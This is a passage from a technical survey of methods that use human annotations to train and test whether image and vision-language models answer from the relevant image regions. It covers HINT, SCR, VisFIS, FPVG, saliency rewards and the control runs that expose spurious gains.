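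The researchers could instead have trained the model to have larger gradients at relevant pixels. They decided against it because even a relevant pixel can rightly have a small gradient, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be.

Choosing λ is also hard. Researchers usually pick the value that works best on held-out data, but those data normally contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the error in the answers are about equally large.

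They tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits with a planted cue, a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without a penalty for relying on the squares, the network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. With the penalty, its test accuracy was about 96%, matching that of the same network trained on clean digits.

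This is good evidence, because the researchers knew that the squares were irrelevant and the test would have exposed a network that still used them. But the method only works if someone already knows about the shortcut and can mark it. The experiment also didn't include a run with the penalty on other pixels. Ross and colleagues note that penalising *all* the gradients can help a network generalise, regardless of the annotations, so some of the improvement might have occurred without marking the squares.

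Another of their experiments makes this less likely. They made tiny pictures that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about three pixels at the top. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. When they penalised it for using the corners, it switched to the other rule, which a general smoothing effect would hardly explain. The switch required annotations for about 5% of the pictures, or for only 50 pictures if every training batch included some of them.

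### Ranking regions as people do

In visual question answering, the best-known shortcut is to answer from the question alone. In one common dataset, about 40% of the questions that begin with "what sport" have the answer "tennis", so a network can do fairly well on them without the picture. VQA-CP rearranges the data so that the usual answers in the test set differ from those in the training set.

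Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used human attention maps to train a network called UpDn for this test. A separate program first detects objects in the picture and describes each with a list of numbers. UpDn then weights the objects by their relevance to the question and picks an answer. The training method, HINT, has three steps:

1. Score each object by how much of the human map falls on it. If the map's average value is 0.6 inside the object's box and 0.1 outside, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86.
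2. Calculate the network's own importance for the object, α. This is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to each number describing the object, added up over the list.
3. Find every pair of objects that the network ranks in the opposite order from people, and add the gap between the two importances to the loss.

In symbols, the loss is

*L* = Σ |α_r′ − α_r| + λ*L*_task,

where the sum covers the misordered pairs and *L*_task is the ordinary error in the answers. Suppose people rank a banana above a bowl and the bowl above a table, while the network gives them importances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Only the banana and the bowl are in the wrong order, so the first term is 0.3. Training can shrink it by making the answer depend more on the banana or less on the bowl.

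Training with human maps, which were available for about 6% of the data, raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. The network's maps also agreed better with human maps on new pictures, though the rank correlation rose only from −0.09 to 0.18.

The researchers also tried training the attention weights, instead of the gradients, to match the human maps. This left accuracy on VQA-CP at 39.4%, no better than before. They argue that even when the weights match the human maps, the later layers can still produce an answer without using the picture. To check, they masked objects and measured how much the answer's score changed. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights, so the attention weights were a poor guide to which objects affected the answer.

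HINT's results by question type also cast some doubt on the grounding explanation. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.3% on yes-or-no questions, but fell slightly on counting questions and rose only from 43.0% to 45.9% on the rest, such as those about colours. Looking at the right parts of an image should help with colour questions too, whereas a network can gain a lot on yes-or-no questions just by no longer repeating the answer that was common in training. Training with deliberately wrong human maps would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but HINT's original experiments didn't include such a test.

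### Relaxing the ranking

Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, changed this approach in two ways. They no longer required the network to rank all objects as people do, and they tried to stop it from using the right object to support a wrong answer. In their example, a man is eating a banana, but the network relies on the banana to answer "hot dog", which is much more common in the training data.

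Their method, SCR, starts with a set *I* of six objects that a person would probably consider. Let *S*(*a*, *v*) be the sensitivity of answer *a* to object *v*, again a sum of gradients, and let *a*\* be the correct answer. The first new term in the loss is

*L*_infl = min over *v* in *I* of Σ max( *S*(*a*\*, *u*) − *S*(*a*\*, *v*), 0 ),

where the sum covers all objects *u* outside the set. It reaches zero as soon as one object in the set matters at least as much as every object outside it. The order of the others is irrelevant, so the annotations can be cruder than a full ranking.

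The second term deals with the hot dog:

*L*_crit = Σ *w*(*a*) [ *S*(*a*, *v*\*) − *S*(*a*\*, *v*\*) ].

Here *v*\* is the object that ranked best in the first term, and the sum covers up to five wrong answers that the network currently ranks above the correct one. The weight *w*(*a*) is small for near-synonyms such as "cattle" for "cow". If the wrong answer "hot dog" has a sensitivity of 0.7 to the banana and the correct answer "banana" has 0.4, the term is 0.3 times the weight, and training reduces this term.

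Wu and Mooney tried three sources for the set of objects. Human attention maps gave 49.1% on VQA-CP, and written explanations by people gave 49.5%. The nouns in the question and its answer, which need no extra annotation, gave 48.5%. Human input improved the score by at most one percentage point over matching words, which in hindsight was a warning. The obvious next step was to choose the objects at random.

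### The same gains from the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran that control for both methods in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They trained UpDn with human cues and with three kinds of bad ones. Inverted cues gave the highest scores to the objects people had ignored. Fixed random cues gave each object a random score, and changing random cues gave it a new one on each pass through the data. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs on VQA-CPv2, the current version of the shifted data, and on VQAv2, where the usual answers stay the same.

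| Training | VQA-CPv2, training data | VQA-CPv2, shifted test | VQAv2, training data | VQAv2, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, no cues | 84.0 | 40.1 | 83.4 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.7 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random cues | 72.0 | 48.1 | 73.0 | 59.5 |
| HINT, changing random cues | 71.9 | 48.1 | 72.9 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 77.9 | 61.3 |
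| SCR, inverted cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 74.1 | 59.1 |
| SCR, fixed random cues | 70.0 | 49.1 | 78.0 | 61.4 |
| SCR, changing random cues | 69.6 | 49.2 | 78.1 | 61.5 |

On the shifted test, HINT gained about eight points whether it pushed the network towards the objects people had marked, away from them, or towards different objects each time. There was no statistically significant difference between the results with the human cues and those with any of the bad cues.

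HINT networks trained with human cues and with bad cues also tended to get the same questions right. They were both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of the test questions, compared with 84% for the human-cue network and plain UpDn. Two networks trained on random cues matched slightly more often, on up to 97% of questions, so the human cues probably had some effect of their own, but they didn't make the networks more accurate.

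Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, which means any measure that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. A network can lower its loss by raising the score of "tennis" whenever the question contains "what sport". This shortcut produces wrong answers in the shifted test, so anything that disrupts it will help, even if the network makes no better use of the picture. If this explanation is right, the same disruption should lower accuracy wherever the shortcut is still useful, and every method in the table did lower accuracy on the training data and on the ordinary VQAv2 test.

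Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain on VQAv2, from 62.9% to 63.4%. The results differ because Selvaraju and colleagues continued training on all the questions, including the many without human maps, while Shrestha and colleagues used only the questions with cues. When Shrestha's group also trained on all the questions, it saw small gains too.

If disruption is what helps, a method without any cues should work as well. Shrestha and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero, including the correct one:

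*L* = error against the correct answers + error against an answer list of all zeros.

With the penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model scored 48.9% on the shifted test, higher than HINT with human maps. Versions that used a changing 1% or all of the data scored 48.5% and 48.2%. The penalty also reduced performance less on the VQAv2 test, where scores were 62.4% to 62.6%.

It is less clear how the penalty helps. If an answer is correct for a share *q* of otherwise identical examples, the combined loss is lowest when its score is *q*/2. A network that reached this minimum would have halved all its scores, so the same answer would still score highest. The benefit must therefore come from how the penalty disturbs training before the network reaches the minimum. The controls are convincing evidence that the gain doesn't require human cues, but weaker evidence that it comes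 from forgetting the usual answers.

Shrestha and colleagues also measured grounding, counting a correct answer as improperly grounded if the object with the highest sensitivity was not among the three that people had ranked highest. With human cues, 70.2% of HINT's correct answers and 80.2% of SCR's were improperly grounded. Both figures were lower than with the bad cues, so training on human annotations had moved the maps somewhat towards the right objects. If there are 36 objects to choose from, as in Wu and Mooney's set-up, a random choice would be improper about 92% of the time.

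However, the 70% is an agreement score, and it could be high because the maps are unfaithful. The sensitivities add up positive and negative gradients, which can cancel out. Bastings and colleagues' tests on text showed the same weakness. FPVG, covered in the next section, changes which objects the network receives instead of relying on a gradient map.

### A method that needs the right annotations

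Ying and colleagues accepted these controls and set out to find a training method that passes them. VisFIS adds four objectives to the ordinary one of answering correctly:

- **Sufficiency.** The network should give the correct answer when it receives only the objects marked as important. The others are replaced by a list of −1s.
- **Uncertainty.** When it receives only the unimportant objects, it should give all answers about the same probability.
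- **Invariance.** The gradient scores of unimportant objects should be close to zero, much as in Ross and colleagues' penalty.
- **Alignment.** The gradient scores of all the objects should be similar to the human scores, as in HINT.

The first two objectives use the annotations to create new training examples, without involving an attribution map, so they act directly on how the network uses its input.

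The researchers tested VisFIS on three datasets, each with an ordinary and a shifted test set. They also retrained HINT and SCR. They added a baseline that hides random objects during training without using annotations, similar to Hase and colleagues' training with masked words. Each cell shows accuracy on the ordinary test set, then on the shifted one.

| Training of UpDn | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
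|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71.4 / 36.8 | 51.8 / 31.8 | 37.5 / 28.8 |
| Random objects hidden | 71.7 / 39.1 | 51.6 / 31.7 | 38.0 / 29.3 |
| HINT | 71.3 / 38.0 | 51.4 / 32.0 | 36.9 / 27.4 |
| SCR | 71.5 / 37.3 | 51.5 / 31.6 | 37.2 / 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 / 43.8 | 54.8 / 34.9 | 38.8 / 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 69.7 / 33.3 | 49.8 / 29.9 | 37.2 / 27.5 |

With random annotations, VisFIS did worse than training on the answers alone, so its gains depend on marking the right objects. VisFIS also improved accuracy on the ordinary tests, which a method that merely disrupts the usual answers should not do. HINT and SCR showed no significant gain over the better of the two baselines. For VQA-HAT, Ying and colleagues left out the yes-or-no questions, which had accounted for most of HINT's original gain.

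The size of the improvement is less certain. The random annotations did harm, so the fairest comparison is with the better baseline, where the gains on the shifted tests are 4.7, 3.1 and 1.9 points. The smallest gain is for VQA-HAT, the only one of the three datasets where people marked the pictures for each question. In CLEVR-XAI and GQA, a program identified the relevant objects. The gain also depends on how the data is split. When the researchers divided CLEVR-XAI in three other ways, VisFIS beat training on answers alone by 2.4 to 3.4 points on the shifted test, compared with 7.0 in the table.

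The gains were also smaller for LXMERT, a network already trained on many pictures and texts. On the shifted CLEVR-XAI test, VisFIS raised LXMERT's accuracy from 73.8% to 74.8%, while random annotations lowered it to 71.8%.

More accurate networks did not necessarily have more plausible maps. On CLEVR-XAI, training for alignment alone raised the rank correlation between the maps and the annotations from 0.29 to 0.37. Full VisFIS was more accurate, but its correlation was 0.23, lower than that of the network trained without annotations. Someone choosing between these networks by agreement score would have rejected the most accurate one. Annotations can therefore be useful for training even when the trained network's maps match them less closely.

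### When a plausible map accompanies a correct answer

Across whole networks, average plausibility correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.14). Ying and colleagues then looked for a clearer pattern in individual answers. They sorted four million predictions that UpDn networks made on CLEVR-XAI into groups by how faithful their maps were, measured by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In the best group for sufficiency, which held 53% of the predictions, the network lost at most one percentage point of confidence when given only the objects the map ranked highest. In the worst group, which held 21%, it lost at least 25 points.

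Among the most faithful maps, the answer was correct about 12.5% of the time when the map matched the annotations least and about 90% of the time when it matched them most. For unfaithful maps, plausibility had almost no relation to whether the answer was correct.

We would expect this if networks usually answer correctly when they rely on the right object and wrongly when they don't. Only a faithful map shows whether the network relied on the right object. The percentages come from curves fitted to the data, and the researchers note that the relationship need not be causal. It may also be unusually strong here, because the bare scenes of CLEVR-XAI contain little else a network could use.

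Ying and colleagues then asked whether tests of whether a network is right for the right reasons can predict its accuracy on shifted data. Their three tests mirror the first three VisFIS objectives: accuracy when only important objects remain, confidence when only unimportant ones remain, and whether adding unimportant objects changes the answer. In each of 10,000 rounds, they fitted a formula to the results of 90 networks and used it to predict the accuracy of ten others on shifted data.

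Predictions based only on accuracy on the ordinary test had a correlation of 0.863. Adding the three right-reason measures lowered it to 0.852, and on their own the measures gave correlations of 0.33, 0.02 and 0.16. The only useful addition was the network's average confidence, which raised the correlation to 0.907, although it didn't help for LXMERT.

The researchers still think a good model should have these properties, but they can't recommend the measures for predicting performance on new data. The measures may be worth keeping because two networks with the same accuracy can differ in whether they rely on the relevant objects, and that difference matters in itself for some uses. But a better right-reason score should not be taken as evidence that a model will perform well under changed conditions.

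### Rewarding vision-language models

Researchers now apply the same idea to vision-language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score adds up rewards for a correct answer, the right format and agreement with people, which is measured by the attention mass inside a box that people marked.

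The attribution map combines attention weights with the information each head takes from a patch and its direct effect on the words of the answer. The attribution passes through the written reasoning between the patches and the answer. Gong and colleagues chose this method largely for speed and acknowledge that slower methods may be more faithful, but it did well in deletion tests against six other methods.

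They trained Qwen2.5-VL on 8,080 questions with human-annotated boxes. The most useful comparison is with a run trained the same way but without the agreement reward.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Share of the map inside the box | Highest point inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Trained without the agreement reward | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Trained with it | 30.1% | 38.6% |

More than half of the improvement in agreement occurred without the agreement reward. Across nine benchmarks, the reward raised average accuracy by 1.5 points over the same control. Over half of that gain came from SalBench, in which the model has to find the odd one out in a picture. Without SalBench, the average gain is about 0.8 points.

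The study lacks a control run with the wrong boxes, such as random ones or boxes from other pictures. This matters particularly because when Gong and colleagues rewarded *only* agreement, without checking the answers, the model still scored higher on average than the run that rewarded correct answers and format. Perhaps looking in the right place is enough to improve the answers. But a response also had to have the right format to earn the agreement reward, so this might be another case where the training helps regardless of where the box is.

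Two further tests leave the same gap. Adding noise to the marked region hurt the trained model more than the original one, and adding noise elsewhere hurt it less. This suggests that training made the model rely more on the marked region, but without a comparison with the no-agreement run, we can't tell whether the reward was responsible. The deletion tests used a model that had not yet been trained on its maps. A map that was faithful before this training may not be faithful after it, because the model may have learned to improve the map without changing what its answer depends on.

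*Self-Saliency*, the method introduced in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, doesn't use human boxes. It takes each sentence in which the model describes something in the picture, uses another program to find the objects mentioned, and rewards the model for attending to them:

reward for a sentence = average attention inside the region / highest attention anywhere in the picture.

The model is therefore rewarded when its attention agrees with its own words. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 64.3 across 25 benchmarks with this reward, and 63.5 after the same training without it. The researchers also reran Saliency-R1, which rewards agreement with human boxes, in this set-up. It averaged 63.6, almost no improvement over training without an attention reward. However, the rerun used a newer model and didn't retune the weight of the reward, which may have put Saliency-R1 at a disadvantage.

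A model can earn this reward by shifting its attention to the regions it describes, or by changing its text to describe regions it already attends to. To separate the two, the researchers gave the same fixed text to the models from before and after training. In the two attention heads used for the reward, the share of attention on the mentioned regions stayed at 46.2%. Across all the heads in that layer, it rose only from 61.2% to 62.1%. Training had hardly changed the model's attention. It had mainly changed the text, which now contained shorter reasoning about larger regions. The text may describe the model's attention more accurately as a result, which would be valuable.

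The border bias described in the previous section affects any reward of this kind. In the four models examined, patches along the border of the picture received 1.2 to 1.5 times as much attention as an even spread would give them, and the most-attended patch was always in a corner. Human boxes covered the border only about half as often as an even spread would. A model could therefore improve its agreement with people by moving attention away from the corners, regardless of the question.

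To test this, they trained one model to attend to a fixed rectangle in the centre and another to attend to the objects named in the question. The two models scored 63.4 and 63.3, no better than training without an attention reward. These are good controls, but the study lacks a run that rewards attention to the objects from a different response. Its error margins cover the choice of test questions but not chance differences between training runs. This omission matters for a gain as small as 0.8 points, especially since dividing by the average attention instead of the highest gave a score of 63.2.

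### Control runs to ask for

Anyone who claims that human annotations taught a model to use the right parts of the input should be able to show that worse annotations don't work as well. The table lists the runs that would test this.

| Extra training run | Explanation if it does as well as human annotations |
|---|---|
| The same further training without the agreement term | More training was enough |
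| Random scores for the regions, redrawn during training | Any disturbance of the training would have helped |
| The annotation for a different question about the same picture | The model gained from attending to prominent objects, whatever the question |
| A fixed shape in the centre of the picture | The model gained from ignoring the borders |
| A penalty that uses no regions, such as pushing all answers towards zero | The model stopped repeating the usual answers |

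The third run is the strictest test because a swapped annotation has a realistic size and shape and covers something people care about. Random scores lack these features, so a method can beat them without learning anything about the question. Testers should leave out pairs of questions that share a region.

Shrestha and colleagues also ask researchers to report accuracy on the training data, since a model that has learned to use the picture should be able to improve on the shifted test without getting much worse on the training data. Accuracy on an ordinary test set is just as important, and researchers should repeat each run several times. They should also choose their settings without looking at the shifted test, or they may select whichever method best cancels that particular shift.

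Finally, a tester should check the trained model with a method that played no part in training it. If training rewarded a gradient map for marking the banana, we would expect the map to improve. A better test would be to change the banana's colour in the picture and see whether the answer changes.

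## Testing whether a model answers from the right region

Human annotations can help to test a model without any attribution map. If people have marked the banana as the thing that matters, a tester can remove it, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. This tests the model, whereas the removal tests described earlier tested the map, because they deleted the parts that the map ranked highest.

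### Three runs for each question

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, built such a test and called it FPVG, after the title. It suits networks that receive a picture as a list of detected objects, because testers can leave objects off the list without painting over any pixels. For each question, they take these steps:

1. Sort the detected objects. An object is relevant if the IoU of its box with an annotated box is above 0.5. It is irrelevant if it covers no more than a quarter of any annotated object.
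2. Run the network on all the objects.
3. Run it on the relevant objects only.
4. Run it on the irrelevant objects only.
5. Count the answer as well grounded if it stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones.

In GQA photographs, an average of 5 out of 91 detected objects were relevant and 62 were irrelevant. The rest fell between the two limits, so they appeared only in the run with all the objects.

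These steps don't depend on whether the answer is correct, so there are four possible combinations of grounding and correctness. Suppose the question is "What colour is the banana?" and the picture shows a yellow banana beside some green apples.

| All objects | Banana only | Everything but the banana | Grounding | Original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | yellow | green | good | correct |
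| brown | brown | green | good | wrong |
| yellow | yellow | yellow | bad | correct |
| green | yellow | green | bad | wrong |

In the second row, the network used the banana but got its colour wrong. In the third, it gave the usual answer for bananas and would have given it even if the image had no banana. In the last, it took the colour from the apples.

The test depends mostly on the run without the relevant objects. When Reich and colleagues left it out, the share of UpDn's answers that counted as well grounded rose from 17.5% to 77.6% on one dataset. A network that ignores the picture always passes the run with only the relevant objects, because its answer stays the same whatever the picture shows.

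### Comparison with importance rankings

To check that well-grounded answers relied more on the relevant objects, Reich and colleagues ranked UpDn's objects by importance in three ways. They used attention weights, GradCAM, and the drop in the answer's score when they left out each object in turn. For a question with five relevant objects, for example, they counted how many were among the top five in the ranking.

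| Ranking | Relevant objects at the top, good grounding | Relevant objects at the top, bad grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 60.9% | 26.6% |
| Leaving out one object | 29.8% | 16.0% |
| GradCAM | 10.4% | 8.5% |

All three differences go in the expected direction, but this is modest support. A random ranking would score about 5%, so GradCAM is barely above chance in both columns. Leaving out objects is a removal test and shares FPVG's weaknesses. The check also relies on agreement scores, which FPVG was meant to replace. The rankings give very different results for the same network and questions.

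### Counting answers instead of averaging probabilities

FPVG resembles sufficiency and comprehensiveness, with the annotated objects as the rationale. Reich and colleagues have two reasons for not simply averaging those scores over a dataset.

Separate averages don't show whether the same answer passes both tests. Suppose one network ignores the picture on half of the questions, so its confidence never drops, and on the other half loses 0.6 of its confidence whichever objects we remove. Its average sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both 0.3. A second network passes both tests on half of the questions, losing nothing with only the relevant objects and 0.6 without them. On the other half it does the reverse and fails both, so its averages are also 0.3. If a loss of 0.6 is enough to change an answer, FPVG gives the first network 0% and the second 50%. UpDn often behaved like the first network.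 Many of its answers lost less than one percentage point of confidence with only the relevant objects, but also lost little without them.

The other reason is that the probability of one answer is hard to interpret without the probabilities of the other answers. An answer can stop being the most probable after falling from 0.41 to 0.405, or remain the most probable after falling from 0.95 to 0.50. Reich and colleagues found both cases in UpDn's results.

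They then compared models of several designs on GQA. OSCAR+ is a Transformer pretrained on large collections of pictures and text. VLR translates the question into a small program and follows fixed rules to look up the relevant objects. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy, all objects | Accuracy, relevant only | Accuracy, irrelevant only | Well-grounded answers | Share of correct answers with bad grounding |
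|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR+ | 70.0% | 71.8% | 50.2% | 26.4% | 71% |
| UpDn | 58.0% | 58.5% | 44.3% | 25.4% | 73% |
| UpDn with VisFIS training | 60.0% | 63.7% | 43.3% | 32.6% | 66% |
| VLR | 57.4% | 61.3% | 36.0% | 36.2% | 57% |

OSCAR+ was the most accurate of the four models, but it still answered half of the questions correctly without the relevant objects. VLR was the least accurate but the best grounded.

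### Why a correct answer should need both grounding and reasoning

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, used FPVG to examine the shifted test sets that researchers rely on to expose shortcuts. They start from a claim about what an ideal test would look like. If no shortcut works, a correct answer requires both grounding and reasoning:

correct answer → grounding and reasoning

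Grounding means using the relevant part of the picture, and reasoning means drawing the right conclusion from whichever part is used. Suppose the question is what colour a banana is. A network has grounding without reasoning if it uses the banana's region but gets the colour wrong, and reasoning without grounding if it identifies a colour correctly but takes it from the apples. Either network could still answer "yellow" by chance or because it has learned to associate bananas with yellow, and an ideal test would rule this out.

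On such a test, no correct answer should have bad grounding. Accuracy should therefore equal the share of answers that are both correct and well grounded, and it should not exceed the share of well-grounded answers. The researchers expect real tests to meet these conditions only roughly.

The results for UpDn on GQA-CP-large were nowhere near them. This dataset shifts the usual answers between training and test, as VQA-CP does.

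| Share of all questions | Ordinary test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Good grounding, correct | 18.65% | 14.94% |
| Good grounding, wrong | 5.65% | 8.52% |
| Bad grounding, correct | 45.89% | 29.66% |
| Bad grounding, wrong | 29.82% | 46.87% |

UpDn answered 64.5% of the questions on the ordinary test correctly, but about 71% of those correct answers (45.9% of all questions) had bad grounding. On the shifted test, it answered 44.6% correctly, and about 67% of those answers (29.7% of all questions) still had bad grounding. LXMERT was more accurate on both tests, but a larger number of its correct answers had bad grounding.

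The framework also helps explain the training experiments in the previous section. A network with better grounding may be no more accurate if it can't reason about the information it uses. Accuracy can also rise without better grounding if shortcuts still work.

### Shifted tests that shortcuts can pass

Changing how often each answer occurs keeps a model from doing well just by giving the most common training answer for each type of question, but other shortcuts still work. Suppose the usual answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the shifted test. A network that ignores the person and relies on the snow, as the wolf classifier did, will do well on both.

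To block such cues, Reich and Schultz built a test called GQA-AUG. They took about 16,000 questions whose answer is the name of an object, such as "cat", and replaced the answer with up to ten others of the same kind, such as "dog" or "bird". The networks received each object as a set of word-based descriptions, so the researchers could turn the cat into a dog by changing its description. The question and the other objects' descriptions stayed the same, so a network that relied on them would tend to answer "cat".

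UpDn got 40.1% of the original questions right but only 16.3% of the altered ones. It answered 3.7% of the altered questions correctly but with bad grounding, much closer to the ideal of zero. VLR, which uses fixed rules, answered 81.2% correctly. The researchers then corrected mistakes in the descriptions of relevant objects in the training data and retrained UpDn, and its accuracy on the altered questions rose to 64.4%. The original network may have relied on shortcuts partly because the right object was often misdescribed. GQA-AUG is a narrow test because it covers only questions about the names of objects and changes descriptions instead of pictures.

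Reich, Putze and Schultz had earlier reported that bad grounding reduces accuracy more on shifted data. For UpDn's well-grounded answers, the number of correct answers per wrong one fell from 1.35 on ordinary data to 0.77 on shifted data. For badly grounded answers, it fell from 1.11 to 0.43. But some of the larger drop follows from how bad grounding is defined. An answer is badly grounded if the network gives it even without the relevant objects, and such an answer will often be the most common one from training, which is usually wrong on shifted data.

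### Sound answers that fail the test

FPVG probably counts too many answers as badly grounded. A person who looks at a banana and says "yellow" may well guess "yellow" when asked again with the banana hidden, because most bananas are yellow. The first answer was still based on the banana. Similarly, the run without the relevant objects shows whether a model could give the answer without them, but not whether it used them when they were there.

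Yes-or-no questions make this worse. If the question is "Is the banana green?" and the answer is "no", then "no" is still reasonable after the banana is removed, but a model would have to switch to "yes" to pass the test. A model that guesses between two answers once the evidence is missing will repeat its original answer half the time, however well it used the evidence before.

Reich and Schultz also report results for open questions alone. On the ordinary GQA-CP-large test, UpDn answered 54.3% of these correctly, and 31.3% were correct with bad grounding. So 58% of the correct answers to open questions had bad grounding, compared with 71% for all questions. By subtraction, the share for the remaining questions, which mostly offer two possible answers, is about 82%. Random guessing would account for only 50%, so UpDn probably relied on shortcuts for many of them, but the headline figure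 of 45.9% overstates how many.

VLR's results support the same conclusion. Its rules look up the objects that the question is about, yet 57% of its correct answers in the earlier table count as badly grounded. It seems more likely that the test penalises many sound answers than that VLR used the wrong objects so often. It is therefore safer to use the percentage to compare models on the same questions than to treat it as the share of correct answers that relied on shortcuts.

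Annotations can also be incomplete. Reich, Putze and Schultz give the example of a question about the colour of a footballer's jersey, for which GQA may list only one of several players in the picture. If testers remove that player, his teammates still show the colour. A model that keeps its answer then scores worse, even though it used valid evidence.

The choice of object detector also matters. When UpDn received its objects from the detector used for OSCAR+, its share of well-grounded answers rose from 25.4% to 33.2%, a slightly larger gain than VisFIS training produced. Better descriptions may really have improved the grounding, but the second detector also found fewer objects, and the two sets of testable questions differed. With the same detector, the simpler UpDn was better grounded than OSCAR+, which is unexpected given the table above.

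As in other removal tests, unnatural inputs are a concern here, particularly when a model receives only the relevant objects. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, studied this with 93 scenes that could be separated into a background layer and one layer for each object. Annotators marked the smallest set of layers from which a person could answer each question. Accuracy fell for all eleven open vision-language models when they received only the marked layers, from an average of 60.4% with the whole picture to 45.5%. The layer format was not the main cause, because accuracy was 58.7% when the models received the whole picture together with all the layers. Gemini-3.7-Flash, a stronger proprietary model, dropped only from 86.2% to 83.3%.

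If a vision-language model changes its answer when it sees only the relevant objects, it may have needed the surrounding scene to interpret them. This matters less for the older networks that Reich and colleagues tested. UpDn, for example, was as accurate with only the relevant objects as with all objects.

Finally, a strict yes-or-no rule ignores any change too small to alter the answer. If removing an object lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.99 to 0.60, the model clearly used the object, but FPVG records bad grounding. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and colleagues found that blacking out the object in question reduced current vision-language models' preference for "yes" over "no", though the answer often stayed "yes". Reporting the loss of confidence for each question alongside the FPVG category would keep this information.

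### Scoring models by their maps

A competing approach keeps the attribution maps and scores the model by how well they agree with people. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024) make a map for every picture in a dataset, compare each map with a human annotation using IoU or the pointing game, and average the results. They present the average as a measure of how often a model decides for the right reasons.

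The score works well on a simple planted cue. A coloured square was added to pictures of handwritten digits, and one network was trained with colours that indicated the digit and another with random colours. Both got over 98% of the test pictures right when the colours were informative. The highest point of a gradient map fell on the digit in 69.9% of pictures for the network trained with random colours, but in only 4.8% for the network trained with informative colours. An advantage over the tests in earlier sections is that the score requires only the location of the digit, so nobody has to suspect the square in advance.

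Their experiments with photographs of faces are less reassuring. They trained a network to recognise smiles on data in which people with black hair were nearly always smiling and people with blond hair were not. The highest point of GradCAM's map never fell on the mouth for this network, but it did 26.3% of the time for a network trained on balanced data. GradCAM seemed to have detected the bias, but the researchers also trained three networks on the balanced data, all with 92% to 93% accuracy, and compared the networks' maps with several parts of the face.

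| Network trained on balanced data | Highest point on the mouth | Highest point on the nose |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 0.2% | 54.3% |
| C | 39.0% | 29.8% |

A tester who had annotated only the mouth would have rejected network B along with the biased one. The researchers present these results as a reason to compare maps with several valid human explanations, since a smile also shows in the cheeks and eyes. But the tester then has to know every acceptable region in advance.

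Ranking models this way also assumes that the maps are equally faithful for all of them. Bang and colleagues scored 195 ImageNet classifiers and found that, with gradient maps, Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks. They attribute this at least partly to the blocky maps that gradients produce for Transformers, and advise against comparing the two designs directly. IoU scores ranged from 0 to 0.2 with gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with GradCAM. Some accurate models scored low and some inaccurate ones scored high, and the score didn't predict how well a model could learn a new set of categories from one example each. A model can also score high while relying on a shortcut inside the object, like the huskies' collars.

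The eye-tracking study *Attention in Reasoning* refines the agreement score by dividing each question into steps. To answer whether a girl in jeans has a bag on her left, for example, a model has to find the jeans, the girl and the bag. For each step, the researchers standardise the attention map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then average the values inside the relevant box. A score of 2 means that the average attention in the box is two standard deviations above the picture's average. When a question is about an object that isn't in the picture, they use objects that often appear with it, which is only a guess at where one should look.

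On questions that ask for an attribute, such as a colour, people who answered correctly scored 4.17 at the relevant step and people who answered wrongly scored 2.03. The link between this score and answering correctly was weaker for models. With attention over detected objects, the correlation was 0.33 for the step that reads an attribute, but close to zero for the step that finds an object. With attention over a plain grid, several correlations were negative.

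In an experiment that doesn't depend on these correlations, the researchers replaced UpDn's attention weights with random ones, and accuracy fell by 7.4 points. When they put the weights on the annotated objects, it rose by 8 points. The location of attention therefore affects the answers, but most correct answers stay correct when it is random. The researchers mention three ways a network can answer correctly with misplaced attention. It can give the usual answer, attend to another object that happens to share the right property, or take in the right object's features without giving that object much weight. In the last case, a low agreement score would be misleading about what the network used, while removing the object could reveal it.

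### Removal tests on vision-language models

Recent tests on vision-language models remove objects from the picture. Lan and colleagues took questions about whether an object is present and kept only those where it was. They then blacked out the object along its exact outline, blacked out the whole box around it, or used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often the models still said the object was there.

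| Model | Original picture | Outline blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |

Blacking out only the baseball glove leaves a glove-shaped hole, which may explain why blacking out the whole box had a larger effect. Replacing the glove avoids this, but the players and the field still suggest a glove. The models showed little preference for either answer when given no picture, so the remaining "yes" answers probably came from the rest of the scene.

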